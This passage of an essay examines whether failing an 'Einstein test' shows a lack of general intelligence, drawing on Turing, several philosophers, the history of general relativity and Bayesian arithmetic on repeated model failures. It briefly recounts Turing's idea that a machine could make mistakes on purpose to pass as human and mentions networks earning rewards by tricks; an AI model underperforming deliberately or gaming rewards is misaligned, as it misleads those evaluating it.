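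Musk's remark is more convincing as a point about timing. Copies of a less gifted machine could do much of the work that people now do long before any machine could match Einstein. Anyone who waited for a machine to pass the Einstein test would probably recognize AGI very late.

### Turing's answers in 1950

Alan Turing gave much of this reply in 1950, when the computer at Manchester could store about 50,000 digits. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and tries to tell which is which.

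Turing raised the objection that the odds in this game are "weighted too heavily against the machine". A man who tried to pass for a computer would give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, but this wouldn't show that he couldn't think. A machine might likewise think, but so differently from a person that it lost the game. Turing called this objection very strong, but answered that it need not trouble us if a machine can play well anyway. He was treating success as strong evidence of thinking, while accepting that a machine that can think might still fail. The Einstein test could work the same way, and it would still serve the purpose of Benrimoh and colleagues, who want to know whether AI can produce transformative science.

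In Turing's sample conversation, the witness can also do badly at a task without failing the test. When the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the witness declines, saying it never could write poetry. Asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, it pauses for about 30 seconds and gives an answer 100 too low. Neither reply would identify it as a machine, because plenty of people can't write sonnets or add reliably. Turing later explains that a machine could make such mistakes on purpose.

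The demand for originality is older still. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built, had "no pretensions to originate anything". Turing took up a variant of her objection, that a machine can never do anything really new. Wolf and Zahavy suspect something similar of language models. Turing asked who could be certain that their own original work had not grown from a seed planted by teaching, or from following well-known general principles.

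It is reasonable to ask how original special relativity was, since Lorentz had already published the formula for converting one observer's time into another's. But doubts about human originality don't show that machines have any, and Einstein's interpretation of the formula was new by any useful standard. Turing also said that machines often surprised him, but this is less persuasive because, by his own account, the surprises came largely from his careless calculations. He was more persuasive when he argued that people expect no surprises from machines because they assume that a mind which learns a fact sees all its consequences at once. Patel made a milder version of this assumption when he asked why models that had read everything had not connected what they read. Alexander's example of "happy" and "perhaps" shows that human minds don't work that way either.

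Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace's remark did not rule out machines that could think for themselves, and that she only lacked evidence that encouraged her to believe in them. Anyone who watches a language model fail the Einstein test is in much the same position. The test gives them no evidence that the model can make great discoveries, but that is not evidence that no such machine can.

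Turing came closest to the modern reply when he discussed a mathematical objection. Results in logic, including one of his own, show that for any particular digital computer there are questions it will answer wrongly or never answer, however long it has. Some people concluded that the human mind was superior. Turing replied that nobody had proved the mind free of such limits, and that we give too many wrong answers ourselves to be very pleased when a machine gives one. He added that a machine's failure could show our superiority only over that machine, and another might be cleverer.

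### Buckner on the idealized human

In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that four standard criticisms of deep neural networks, the family of programs that includes language models, all rest on a biased comparison with humans. Critics say that these networks need too much data, break down easily, work in ways nobody can see, and find tricks for earning a reward instead of solving the problem. He thinks the critics are measuring the networks against an idealized human who learns from a handful of examples and always understands what he is doing. Real people fall short of that ideal. Many students, for example, have passed an exam by learning what the examiner likes.

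His criticism applies only partly to the Einstein test. Einstein was a real person who discovered general relativity, so expecting a machine to match him is not an idealized standard. The standard becomes idealized only when a critic expects a single machine to match the best work of many different people.

The complaint about data is also harder to dismiss than the others. Chen and colleagues answer it with the example of a chess master who takes ten years to reach a level that someone else reaches in one, but then plays just as well. That is a fair answer if intelligence consists of skills a system already has. But general intelligence includes coping with unfamiliar tasks, and someone who needs ten years to get used to each new one copes worse, so the speed of learning is part of what we want to measure.

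### "Did not" and "could not"

Defenders of the test can object that most humans' failure to find general relativity does not show that they were incapable of finding it. Einstein found it, and most other people never had his training, time or interest in gravity. A woman who grew up in Lisbon may speak no Hungarian, but she could have learned it. Perhaps the surgeon could likewise have found general relativity, while the failing machine could not, just as a parrot could not learn Hungarian however long it lived in Budapest.

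The comparison with Hungarian makes the objection look stronger than it is. We know that almost anyone can learn Hungarian because almost everyone who grows up in Hungary does. We have no similar evidence that almost anyone could discover a new theory of gravity. Thousands of students now learn general relativity from textbooks, but following the theory is much easier than inventing it. The objection holds only if every generally intelligent adult could have found the theory in the right circumstances. Einstein's success shows that some human could, which is hardly any evidence that all of them could. The reply holds if even one generally intelligent person could not have found it with good teachers and plenty of time. Nobody can prove that such a person exists, but it is very hard to believe that none does.

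"Could" also means different things depending on how much help we imagine:

| Claim | The surgeon | A machine that fails one test |
|---|---|---|
| Did not find general relativity | True | True |
| Could not find it with what she or it now knows | Almost certainly true | Likely, if the test was fair and the machine had many attempts |
| Could not find it after the best training and years of work | Unknown, but probably true of many surgeons | Unknown |

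A defender who uses the last row for the surgeon, allowing her a physics degree and ten free years, must do the same for the machine. It would then get better training, more time and more attempts, and we can learn little from a single failure about what it would do with them. The defender might answer that a retrained model is a different system, while the surgeon is still the same person after her degree. In that case we should compare the machine and the surgeon as they are now, and the surgeon also fails the test.

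### Excuses for human failure

A defender of the Einstein test might ask what stopped the surgeon rather than what she could have done. The idea comes from the philosopher Edward Feser's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), which attacks the Comment rather than defending the test. Feser distinguishes what a thing essentially is from what follows from its nature. Water is clear because of its chemical composition, but being clear isn't what makes it water. For him, intelligence is essentially the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another. The ability to do mathematics or science follows from that capacity, but immaturity or brain damage can block that ability. On his view, then, an infant's inability to do physics doesn't count against the claim that humans are intelligent.

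On this view, the surgeon's circumstances keep her from reaching general relativity, so her failure is not evidence about her intelligence. A defender can add, as in the resources argument, that circumstances don't excuse a machine that has read everything and never tires.

An AI system's failure can be excused, however, by things like the shortage of old text and its lack of a lasting memory. More importantly, a person can fail without an excuse and still count as generally intelligent. A physicist with a good doctorate, a permanent post and a lifelong interest in gravity might work on it for forty years and discover nothing important, even though nothing blocked her, as far as anyone can tell. Her colleagues might say that she had no great talent for new ideas, but none of them would say that she lacked general intelligence. If we accept this, the surgeon's lack of training can't explain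 why we are lenient toward her.

Feser's distinction also leaves it unclear which failures are excusable. One of his readers noted that circumstances can stop a person even from forming concepts and reasoning logically, which are supposed to be the essence of intelligence. To tell whether an ability is blocked or absent, we need some other evidence of it. We know that infants grow up, but for a machine the evidence would have to come from its other abilities or from how it works.

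A reader at Leiter Reports thought that machines deserve less leniency than people because they have far more data, memory and energy. He likened the Comment's argument to firing a shell from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's, and announcing that one has achieved flight. He suggested comparing the machine with a human who has the same energy and space. That comparison is a sensible measure of efficiency, but testers could apply it to any task, and general relativity would be an odd choice because almost every human would score zero.

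### Can behaviour show intelligence at all?

Chen and colleagues infer that machines are intelligent the same way we infer that other people are, from conversation and problem-solving rather than by looking inside their heads. Several critics reject this inference. If they are right, the expert-level results in the Comment may show nothing about intelligence and can't make up for a failure on the Einstein test.

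Feser thinks the Comment's definition is too broad to separate intelligence from imitation, much as "a yellowish metal" is too broad to separate gold from pyrite. He compares AI developers to stage magicians like Penn and Teller, who would not be doing magic even if it were real, because sleight of hand is the wrong sort of method. He argues that a computer responds only to the physical properties of symbols, not their meaning, so it can only produce a better imitation.

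The analogy works for magicians because everyone agrees that sleight of hand isn't magic, but people disagree about whether a computer's methods can amount to thinking. Neurons also respond to physical signals, and most scientists suppose that human thought somehow comes from them. Feser's argument against machines depends on his view that human thought is more than this physical activity, which he defends at length in his book *Immortal Souls*.

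Alfredo Vannacci (2026) makes a related objection, without any claim about souls, in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*. He argues that people and language models shouldn't both be treated as black boxes and judged by their output. We don't fully understand how human minds produce their behaviour, and intelligence is our name for what we find in them. But engineers built language models to predict text, and he thinks this known mechanism is enough to explain their behaviour. To establish AGI, he would want evidence of behaviour that the mechanism can't fully explain.

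No machine could meet that condition, because a machine's mechanism produces everything it does. If neuroscientists completely explained the brain, we wouldn't conclude that nobody was intelligent. "It predicts text" describes what developers trained the model to do, but doesn't explain how the model gets from a new problem to a correct proof.

Neither critic's argument supports the Einstein test. If Feser is right, a machine that wrote out the equations of general relativity would only be imitating a physicist, and by Vannacci's standard, its mechanism would be enough to explain its success. Whether it passed or failed, the machine would lack intelligence, or at least we would have no good reason to credit it with any. Neither objection defeats the reply, because the reply doesn't depend on an inference from a machine's behaviour. It needs only the premise that typical adults are generally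 intelligent, which both critics can accept.

The philosopher P. D. Magnus doubts the Comment's question more than its reasoning. In *Turing cycles*, he describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so machines have it in one sense and lack it in another. He also objects to the Comment's slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that makes people think of superintelligence and robots from films. If intelligence is a bag of loosely related abilities, a failure to invent a theory of gravity is evidence about one of them and little evidence about the rest. But then expert-level results in other fields don't justify a simple "yes" either.

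In a comment at Daily Nous, the philosopher of physics Tim Maudlin argues against judging intelligence by behaviour alone. He imagines an enormous table that lists a suitable reply to every possible typed message. The table could pass any typed test, but only the people who wrote it would be intelligent. He says we can trust a quick glance at the fruit in a grocer's shop, but not if we know that skilled people have been making imitation fruit. When a person solves a problem, we know that a human brain did it. Maudlin thinks we should also consider what we know about a computer's origins, and that, given the origins of today's machines, we can't infer from their behaviour that they are intelligent.

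The lookup table is a good reason to be suspicious of examination results, since a model may have seen the answers, but it is a weaker objection to success on an Einstein test. If nobody knew general relativity in 1911 and no later knowledge leaked into the training data, nobody could have put the theory into the machine for it to look up. Maudlin would still refuse to judge by output alone, but his rule is to use all the available information, and the theory's absence from the training data would be an important piece of that information.

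## One person or a community: how general relativity was found

Both sides so far compare the machine with an individual, either Einstein or the surgeon. A third position rejects both comparisons on the grounds that communities make discoveries over generations. *Limits to Learning*, an essay on an online forum about AI, applies this to Einstein. Galileo's principle of relativity, Maxwell's equations, Bernhard Riemann's geometry of curved spaces and the Michelson–Morley experiment were all part of the culture around him, and his brain "just happened to be the one in which these ideas recombined and mutated first". On this view, no human found general relativity alone, so nobody should expect a single machine to do so.

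The history of general relativity is a good test of this claim. Many of Einstein's letters survive, along with a notebook from the winter of 1912–13, and historians have used them to work out how he found the theory, who helped him, and how close anyone else came.

### Light and gravity, 1907 to 1912

In 1907 Einstein was a clerk at the patent office in Bern, writing a review of special relativity, and he could fit every branch of physics into the theory except gravity. When he tried the obvious ways of including it, a falling body's acceleration depended on its sideways speed and its internal energy, whereas real bodies all fall alike. Norton (2020), in *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics*, explains that the equivalence principle gave Einstein one kind of gravity that behaved correctly, the kind in the accelerating box. He could calculate what happens there and try to extend the results to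 real gravity, and in this way he worked out that gravity slows both clocks and light.

He published nothing more on gravity until 1911, when he was a professor in Prague and realized that astronomers might be able to see starlight bend as it passed the Sun. His formula for the speed of light was

c = c₀(1 + Φ/c₀²),

where c₀ is the speed of light far from any mass and Φ is the gravitational potential, which is zero far away and becomes more negative closer to the Sun. The side of a light beam nearer the Sun therefore lags slightly behind the other side, and the beam turns toward the Sun. Einstein calculated a deflection of 0.83 seconds of arc for light that just grazes the Sun. His final theory gives about 1.7, twice as much apart from rounding and the constants he used. In 1911 he had allowed for gravity's effect on time but still assumed that space was flat, and the curvature of space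 supplies the other half.

A rival contributed to the next step. Sauer (2013), in *Marcel Grossmann and his contribution to the general theory of relativity*, describes how the physicist Max Abraham published a theory of gravity early in 1912 that seemed to yield Einstein's formula with very little effort. Einstein objected that Abraham's mathematics only worked if the speed of light was constant, while his theory required it to vary. Abraham gave way and applied his formula only to events very close together:

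ds² = dx² + dy² + dz² − c²dt².

This is Pythagoras's theorem extended to spacetime. It gives the separation ds between two neighbouring events from their differences in position and time. The speed of light, c, can now vary from place to place. Einstein used the same expression in a paper that February, and the mathematics of the final theory developed from it.

Einstein's own first equation for gravity that year was also wrong. It violated the rule that every action has an equal and opposite reaction, so momentum was not conserved. He fixed this by letting the energy of the gravitational field act as a source of gravity, but he then had to accept, reluctantly, that the equivalence principle held only in infinitely small regions.

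Norton concludes that the vivid ideas in popular accounts, such as the physicist in the accelerating box, could not alone have led Einstein to the theory. Einstein also relied on duller requirements, such as conservation of energy and momentum and agreement with Newton's theory when gravity is weak. When these conflicted with the equivalence principle, he gave them priority. This is hard to reconcile with Zahavy's view that the principle was the great jump and that much of the rest was deduction.

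### Grossmann's mathematics and the wrong turn

Einstein moved back to Zurich in the summer of 1912. Around that time he had the idea that makes general relativity so different from earlier theories. He replaced the formula for ds² with a more general one,

ds² = Σ gᵢₖ dxᵢ dxₖ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of the four coordinates of spacetime. The coefficients gᵢₖ, ten of them independent, convert differences in coordinates into distances and times at each point. Together they form the metric, and Einstein took the metric to be the gravitational field. Straumann (2011), in *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity*, has him already convinced of this when he arrived. Sauer thinks we can't tell whether the idea came before or after he began talking to Marcel Grossmann, a former classmate who was now a professor of mathematics there.

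Einstein needed an equation that would determine the metric from the matter present, but he didn't know the mathematics. A mutual friend recalled more than forty years later that Einstein had begged Grossmann to help him "or else I'll go crazy". Grossmann found that Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro and Tullio Levi-Civita had set out the necessary methods in 1901, building on work by Riemann and others.

According to Sauer, Grossmann not only searched the library but also recognized the metric as what we now call a tensor, a set of quantities that change in a fixed way when the coordinates change. If an equation between tensors holds in one coordinate system, it holds in all of them, a property called general covariance. Grossmann also drew Einstein's attention to Riemann's measure of curvature and reduced it to a simpler one, now called the Ricci tensor. Ricci had published this tensor in 1904, but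 it wasn't in the 1901 paper, so Grossmann may have reinvented it.

Any estimate of how much of the work was Grossmann's is partly guesswork. *Was Einstein a Lone Genius?* (2023) calls Einstein "in essence, an autodidact" and notes that he wrote equations in his notebook without explaining where they came from. Every entry is in Einstein's handwriting, but Grossmann's name appears beside two of the most important expressions.

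That winter they came very close to the answer twice. They wrote down the correct equations for weak gravity, but Straumann thinks Einstein rejected them largely because they implied that space around a mass is slightly curved, and he was sure it must be flat. The same assumption had halved his value for the bending of light. They also considered and rejected the equations Einstein would publish on 4 November 1915. Janssen and Renn (2015), in *Arch and scaffold*, trace that rejection to how he used coordinates. To compare the equations with Newton's, he simplified them by choosing special coordinates, which is legitimate, but he then treated the simplified equations as the theory itself. In that form they failed for rotating coordinates, so he gave them up.

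In June 1913 Einstein and Grossmann published the *Entwurf* ("outline") theory, which had nearly all the elements of general relativity except the right equations. Michele Besso, an engineer and a friend from Einstein's student days, helped him calculate what it implied for Mercury's orbit. The theory accounted for only 18 of the 43 unexplained seconds of arc per century, but Einstein kept it.

### The corrected equations of 1915

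The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström had a competing theory that kept the flat spacetime of special relativity and gave gravity a single potential. Einstein wrote to him that this violated the equivalence principle. Nordström admitted it but did not see "a sufficient reason to reject the theory", according to *The Einstein-Nordström Theory* (2012). In 1913 he revised the theory to include a version of the principle. Besso later found that the revised theory predicted a shift in Mercury's orbit of 7 seconds of arc in the wrong direction. Einstein and the Dutch physicist Adriaan Fokker showed that Nordström's theory could also be written in terms of curved spacetime, which gave Einstein a clearer view of his own theory.

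Janssen and Renn (2015), in *Einstein was no lone genius*, credit Besso with questions and criticism as well as calculations. He asked whether the *Entwurf* equations determined the Sun's gravitational field uniquely. This question probably led Einstein to his "hole argument", which seemed to prove that generally covariant equations could never do so for any gravitational field. The argument was mistaken, but it reassured Einstein that he had been right to give up general covariance. In August 1913 Besso also warned him that the theory failed for rotating coordinates, but Einstein ignored the warning.

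In September 1915 Einstein checked the point again and found that Besso was right. He asked Erwin Freundlich, an astronomer in Berlin, to look for the mistake as "a fellow human being with unspoiled brain matter". Freundlich couldn't find it. In October Einstein discovered that his argument for the *Entwurf* equations was also faulty.

He presented four papers to the Prussian Academy on consecutive Thursdays that November. The first paper returned to the equations of 1912–13, in which a measure of curvature Rᵢₖ was proportional to Tᵢₖ, the energy and momentum of matter:

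Rᵢₖ = −κTᵢₖ.

The second made these equations generally covariant by means of a doubtful assumption about the nature of matter. The third accounted for Mercury's full 43 seconds of arc. The fourth dropped the doubtful assumption and added a term instead:

Gᵢₖ = −κ(Tᵢₖ − ½gᵢₖT).

Here Gᵢₖ is the Ricci tensor, κ is a constant proportional to Newton's constant of gravity, and T is a single number calculated from Tᵢₖ and the metric. These are the equations of general relativity.

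Einstein later claimed that he had found the field equations by following the mathematics. Janssen and Renn argue that this is highly misleading, and that he used the *Entwurf* theory as scaffolding. He had worked out how energy, momentum and coordinates fitted together in the faulty theory, and most of that structure survived when he changed his definition of the gravitational field. He could do the Mercury calculation within days because he and Besso had already done a very similar one in 1913. The faulty theory delayed him by almost three years, but his work on it helped him correct it.

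### What a machine could know in 1911

This history makes it possible to say what a machine with a 1911 cutoff would start with:

| Ingredient | In print by the end of 1911? | Where Einstein got it |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence of gravity and acceleration | Yes, since 1907 | His own idea |
| Bending of starlight by the Sun | Yes, at half the final value | His own calculation |
| Energy and momentum as one quantity | Yes, from Hermann Minkowski (1907–8) and Max Laue's textbook (1911) | Other physicists' work |
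| Mathematics of curved spaces | Yes, set out in 1901 | Grossmann |
| Mercury's unexplained drift | Yes, for decades | Astronomers' work |
| Energy and momentum in curved spacetime | No, Friedrich Kottler published this in 1912 | Kottler |
| The metric as the gravitational field | No | His own idea, perhaps with Grossmann's help |
| The field equations | No | Three years of work, with help and criticism |

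The machine could have much of the relevant work in its training data, so it wouldn't need Grossmann to find the paper by Ricci and Levi-Civita. But that paper was in French, and Einstein, Minkowski and Laue wrote in German, so a model trained only on English texts would miss much of the best material. Moving the training cutoff from the beginning of 1911 to the end would add Einstein's paper on light, which gives a strong hint about which problem to work on.

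The training data could not include Besso's questions, Grossmann's explanations or Einstein's arguments with Abraham and Nordström, because they all came after 1911 or were not published at the time. A machine working alone would have to criticize its own ideas, and Einstein was not good at that. He dismissed Besso's warning about rotation and rejected a suggestion from Besso that resembled the answer to the hole argument Einstein himself reached two years later.

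The machine might have the advantage of calculating faster than Einstein, who tested only a few theories against Mercury's orbit because each calculation took a lot of work. If he had applied this test to the equations in his notebook in the winter of 1912–13, without the restrictions he had placed on them, he would have found the full 43 seconds of arc. The machine could test every candidate this way. It would still need to come up with a theory in which the metric is the gravitational field, but after that it might avoid Einstein's wrong turn.

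An examiner who judged Einstein's work on gravity in June 1913 would have failed him. He had been thinking about the problem for six years and had just published a theory with the wrong equations, the wrong value for Mercury and the wrong value for the bending of light. Asking a machine for a single long answer to one question is therefore a much harder test than the one Einstein passed. To be fair, the testers would have to let it publish a mistaken theory, hear objections and continue for years, or for however long the same amount of work would take it.

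### Would someone else have found it?

If Einstein merely happened to be first, other people should have been close behind. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that this is the normal pattern in science. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 discoveries that two or more people made independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus, and Darwin and Wallace with natural selection. Merton thought that many other discoveries have only one discoverer because the other people working on them stopped when they read that someone had the answer.

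Special relativity fits this pattern well. Lorentz had the formulas and Poincaré had many of the ideas, so someone would plausibly have completed the theory within a few years without Einstein. General relativity is a poor fit. According to *What is (not) wrong with scalar gravity?*, Abraham, Nordström, Laue and Gustav Mie were all looking for a theory of gravity within special relativity, an approach Einstein had rejected. They were able physicists who knew most of what he knew, but none of their work was leading to his equations.

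David Hilbert, one of the leading mathematicians of the day, came closest. He heard Einstein lecture on the *Entwurf* theory at Göttingen in the summer of 1915 and began working on the problem. On 20 November he presented his own equations, five days before Einstein's final paper. But page proofs found in the 1990s show that he still accepted the hole argument and restricted the coordinates. He dropped the restriction only later, before the paper was published in March 1916. Part of one sheet of the proofs is missing, and a few writers have argued that it contained the correct equations. Even if it did, Hilbert would not be an independent discoverer, because he started from Einstein's idea that the metric is the gravitational field.

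Norton suggests why general relativity might be an exception. In most great discoveries in physics, he says, the theory could be found in new experimental results once someone worked out how to interpret them. Special relativity could be found in the results on electricity and magnetism, which many physicists were studying. For general relativity, the most important observation was that all bodies fall alike, which physicists had known since the seventeenth century. No new result forced other physicists to seek a new theory of gravity, and few did. When Max Planck and Walther Nernst recruited Einstein for Berlin in 1913, they mainly wanted his help with quantum physics.

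Diana Kormos-Buchwald, director of the Einstein Papers Project, told Caltech that others would probably have made Einstein's discoveries eventually. There is some support for this in the case of general relativity. Pitts (2016), in *Einstein's Physical Strategy, Energy Conservation, Symmetries, and Stability*, points out that Einstein relied on energy conservation and the analogy with electromagnetism, much as particle physicists did when they later derived his equations. They might have found the equations without him, but it's hard to be sure because they knew what answer they were looking for.

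But the result of the test depends on how much time is allowed. Particle physicists developed their route to general relativity decades after 1915. If it would have taken that long without Einstein, then all the other physicists, working together with the knowledge of 1911, would have failed a test that gave them four years. Nobody would infer that they lacked general intelligence. The reply about the surgeon therefore applies more widely than its defenders usually claim, since even a whole community of experts can be generally intelligent and fail.

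### Cumulative culture

The historical evidence supports part of the community position. Einstein depended on other people's mathematics, physics and criticism, but not many others were about to discover general relativity. The position also rests on a broader theory of human intelligence, which *Limits to Learning* takes from *The Secret of Our Success*, a 2015 book by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich.

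Henrich argues that humans owe their success less to individual cleverness than to cumulative culture. People copy what others have learned, occasionally improve it, and pass it on, so a society comes to know far more than any of its members could work out alone. European explorers starved in parts of the Arctic where Inuit families lived comfortably. The explorers were just as intelligent, but they hadn't inherited the Inuit's knowledge of how to hunt seals, build snow houses and make warm clothing.

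People find it easy to believe that they could have invented whatever they learned easily, and the essay adds counting as an example. Children learn to count to a hundred so early that it seems natural, but the Pirahã of the Amazon have words only for roughly "one", "two" and "many". Europeans used Roman numerals for well over a thousand years without inventing the far more convenient system that they eventually took from Arabic books.

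This weakens the argument that Einstein's success shows what the design of the human brain allows, because the brain could produce general relativity only in a community that already had calculus, electromagnetism and special relativity. The same brain 20,000 years ago could not have done it. But the essay goes too far in claiming that humans and chimpanzees differ little or not at all in individual intelligence. In one well-known experiment, two-and-a-half-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees at problems involving space, quantity and cause, and much better at learning from others. However, those children grow up to do algebra, which nobody has managed to teach a chimpanzee.

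Cumulative culture is also a weaker excuse for a machine's failure to rediscover general relativity than it may seem. The generations of work that Einstein inherited are recorded in books, and a machine with a 1911 cutoff has been trained on them, so comparing one machine with the whole of human history is misleading. The machine lacks only the community of Einstein's own time, perhaps a dozen people who made, corrected or prompted the steps between 1911 and 1915.

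Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, uses the same history to set a more demanding standard, comparing AI systems with humanity as a whole. Humans together created language, mathematics and science without an outside teacher, whereas language models learn from what humans wrote. On this view, the impressive human achievement is the whole process of developing physics from nothing, and the Einstein test covers only one late step of it. A system might pass the test and still be unable to continue science by itself for another century. It might also be able to take many smaller steps even if it failed.

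Byrnes's comparison helps us see what a self-sufficient intelligence would have to do, but not how quickly it would have to do it. People with brains much like ours lived for well over 100,000 years without anything we would call science. A community of machines that made no progress in physics for a month, or even a thousand years, would have done no worse than most human communities. Humans could also test their ideas against the physical world, so a fair comparison would require giving the machines instruments, or at least observations.

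### A population that always fails

The community position seems to defend only a model working alone, whose failure would resemble a failure by Einstein without Grossmann or Besso. It would not defend a population of copies, such as Musk imagined. Suppose that testers gave a thousand copies the library of 1911 and let them divide the work, publish papers and criticise one another's theories. If they failed to find general relativity in run after run, the natural comparison would be with the community that found it in four years.

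General relativity is a better target for this experiment than most discoveries because it needed little new data. Astronomers had already tabulated Mercury's orbit, and they did not confirm the theory's new value for the bending of light until 1919. A population with no laboratory would therefore be at a much smaller disadvantage in discovering general relativity than in discovering radioactivity.

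The comparison still unfairly favours the humans, because we chose this community after seeing that it succeeded. Many others with equally able members failed, including generations of physicists who tried to describe the ether and several theorists who tried to reduce all matter to electromagnetism. This repeats the mistake of comparing the machine with Einstein and forgetting the surgeon. A fairer test would give the machines many problems of a similar size and compare their success rate with that of human communities that had the same knowledge and a similar amount of time.

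How the machines were organized would matter as well. Djajadikerta, in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, argues that great changes of theory depend on social conditions, such as who gets to do research and what they are rewarded for. He mentions Bell Labs and the early Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, small groups whose institutions protected them while they pursued unpromising ideas. He suggests comparing populations of AI agents that differ in only one respect, such as small isolated teams and large connected ones, to learn which arrangement leads to more new concepts. If every arrangement failed, testers could look for the cause in the model instead of the organization, since all copies of the model may share the same blind spots.

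### Who takes the decisive step?

Defenders of the Einstein test can accept the historians' account of Grossmann and Besso and still reply that communities advance through individuals who can take the decisive step. Einstein alone proposed in 1907 that gravity and acceleration were equivalent. Grossmann knew the geometry but had no physical problem to apply it to, and was somewhat sceptical of physics. Besso could see that an equation failed but did not produce a better one. Another mathematician could have directed Einstein to Ricci and Levi-Civita if Grossmann had been unavailable, but a replacement for Einstein is much harder to name. If no copy of a model can do what he did, adding more copies will only produce more papers like Abraham's and Nordström's.

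The reply is right about Einstein's importance. The community of Abraham, Nordström, Mie and Laue had nearly the same information he did, but without him their work was leading toward other theories of gravity. The reply also identifies a way a large population of machines could fail even with more computing power.

But it doesn't show that every general intelligence must be able to take such a step. A community may need only one member who can, and the others are still generally intelligent. There was also more than one decisive step. The equivalence principle, the metric and the final equations came years apart, and Einstein needed help with at least the last. Abraham's mistaken theory pushed him toward the metric, and Besso saw the flaw in the 1913 theory two years before Einstein did. General relativity came partly from Einstein's own ability and partly from his having the right people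 to argue with.

Einstein himself could not repeat the feat. He spent much of his last thirty years trying to find a theory uniting gravity with electromagnetism and failed, even though he had assistants, fame, all the time he wanted and a better knowledge of general relativity than almost anyone alive.

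## What a failure is worth as evidence

Failure at a very hard task is weaker evidence about intelligence than success is. Einstein's later failures don't make people doubt his intelligence, because he had already shown what he could do by developing general relativity.

### Sufficient and necessary signs

A sign of an ability is sufficient if nobody without the ability shows it, and necessary if everybody with the ability does. Beating a grandmaster is close to a sufficient sign of being good at chess, but it isn't necessary, because most good players never do it. Knowing how the knight moves is necessary but not sufficient, because beginners know it too. We therefore learn almost nothing about a player's ability from a loss to a grandmaster, but we learn a great deal if the player doesn't know how the knight moves.

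People have treated success on the Einstein test both as a sufficient sign of general intelligence and as a necessary one. In some press reports, a machine that succeeds "is AGI." That makes success a sufficient sign, and if it is only that, a failure shows nothing. Under Hassabis's own definition, success is a necessary sign, so a single real inability is decisive. But ordinary adults would fail the test too, so success can't be a necessary sign of the intelligence they have.

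### A single failure

Few signs are perfectly sufficient or perfectly necessary, so it is more useful to ask how far a failure should change our minds. Bayes' rule answers this. It takes the probability we gave a hypothesis before the test, called the prior, and turns it into the probability we should give it afterwards, called the posterior. For a hypothesis H and a failure F,

P(H | F) = P(H) × P(F | H) / [P(H) × P(F | H) + P(not H) × P(F | not H)],

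where P(F | H) is the probability of failure if the hypothesis is true. The result depends on the prior and on the likelihood ratio, which is P(F | H) divided by P(F | not H). If the ratio is 1, the failure was equally likely either way and we should not change our minds at all.

Suppose we assign a prior probability of 0.5 to H, the hypothesis that a system has the general intelligence of a typical adult. Suppose also that such a system fails the Einstein test with probability 0.999999, and that a system without general intelligence always fails. (These numbers, like those in the Bayesian examples below, are invented.) A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.999999 and lowers the probability of H to 0.49999975. A task that most adults can do, such as splitting a restaurant bill, would be a more informative test.

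A defender of the test can use the resources argument to object to the figure of 0.999999. Suppose a machine with an adult's intelligence, a complete library and no need for sleep would pass one time in ten. A failure would then lower the probability of general intelligence from 0.5 to 0.47. If the machine would pass half the time, a failure would lower it to 0.33. I think the dispute should be about the machine's chance of passing. But nobody knows that chance, because no person of ordinary ability has ever had those advantages. A defender who wants the failure to count for much has to argue that the chance is high.

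### Ten thousand failures

A more ambitious hypothesis is easier to refute. Let H now be that the system can match the best humans, and suppose that such a system has one chance in a thousand of finding general relativity in each long attempt. Odds this low could be reasonable even for a system that matches Einstein, since Abraham, Nordström and Mie were excellent physicists and didn't find the theory. Suppose again that the system always fails if H is false.

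After one failure the probability of H drops only from 0.5 to 0.49975. But testers can run a program many times. If 10,000 attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one tells us nothing more about the result of another once we know whether H is true, the probability that a system as good as the best humans fails every time is

0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045,

or about one in 22,000. The posterior is also about 0.000045. This would be very strong evidence that the system is not AGI in Hassabis's sense.

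The same 10,000 failures would be almost no evidence against the system being as intelligent as a typical adult. If a system that intelligent had a one-in-a-million chance of success per attempt, it would fail all 10,000 with probability 0.99, so our confidence that the system is that intelligent would fall only from 0.5 to 0.4975.

### Copies that fail together

The calculation about the best humans assumed independence, but copies of one model share parameters and training. If the model learned a false assumption from its training data, like Einstein's about flat space, every copy would have it.

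Suppose that a fifth of the systems that can match the best humans have a blind spot of this kind, which makes every copy fail at this one problem. The probability of 10,000 failures from a system that can match the best humans is then

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.000045 ≈ 0.20004.

The failures are now only about five times more likely if the system can't match the best humans than if it can, and the posterior probability that it can is 0.17 instead of 0.000045. Running a million copies wouldn't help, because extra runs shrink only the second term. Someone who was 90% confident beforehand that the system could match the best humans should still be 64% confident afterwards.

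If the hypothesis is that language models in general can match the best humans, testers could try to avoid this problem by using several different models. If three models each have a one-in-five chance of having a blind spot, independently of the others, the chance that all three have one is 0.008. But different models may share blind spots, which would make that chance higher.

The evidence suggests that different models often don't fail independently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how hundreds of models answered multiple-choice questions. In one set of results, covering 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, when random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. In another, covering 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Models from the same company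 agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This weakens the case for trying to make the Einstein test more reliable by entering the best model from each laboratory.

When two models fail on the same questions, this is weaker evidence of a shared blind spot than it seems. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two unrelated models will agree more often than chance if both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. Kim and colleagues avoid much of this problem by looking at which wrong answer the models choose, though unrelated models may still choose the same one because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

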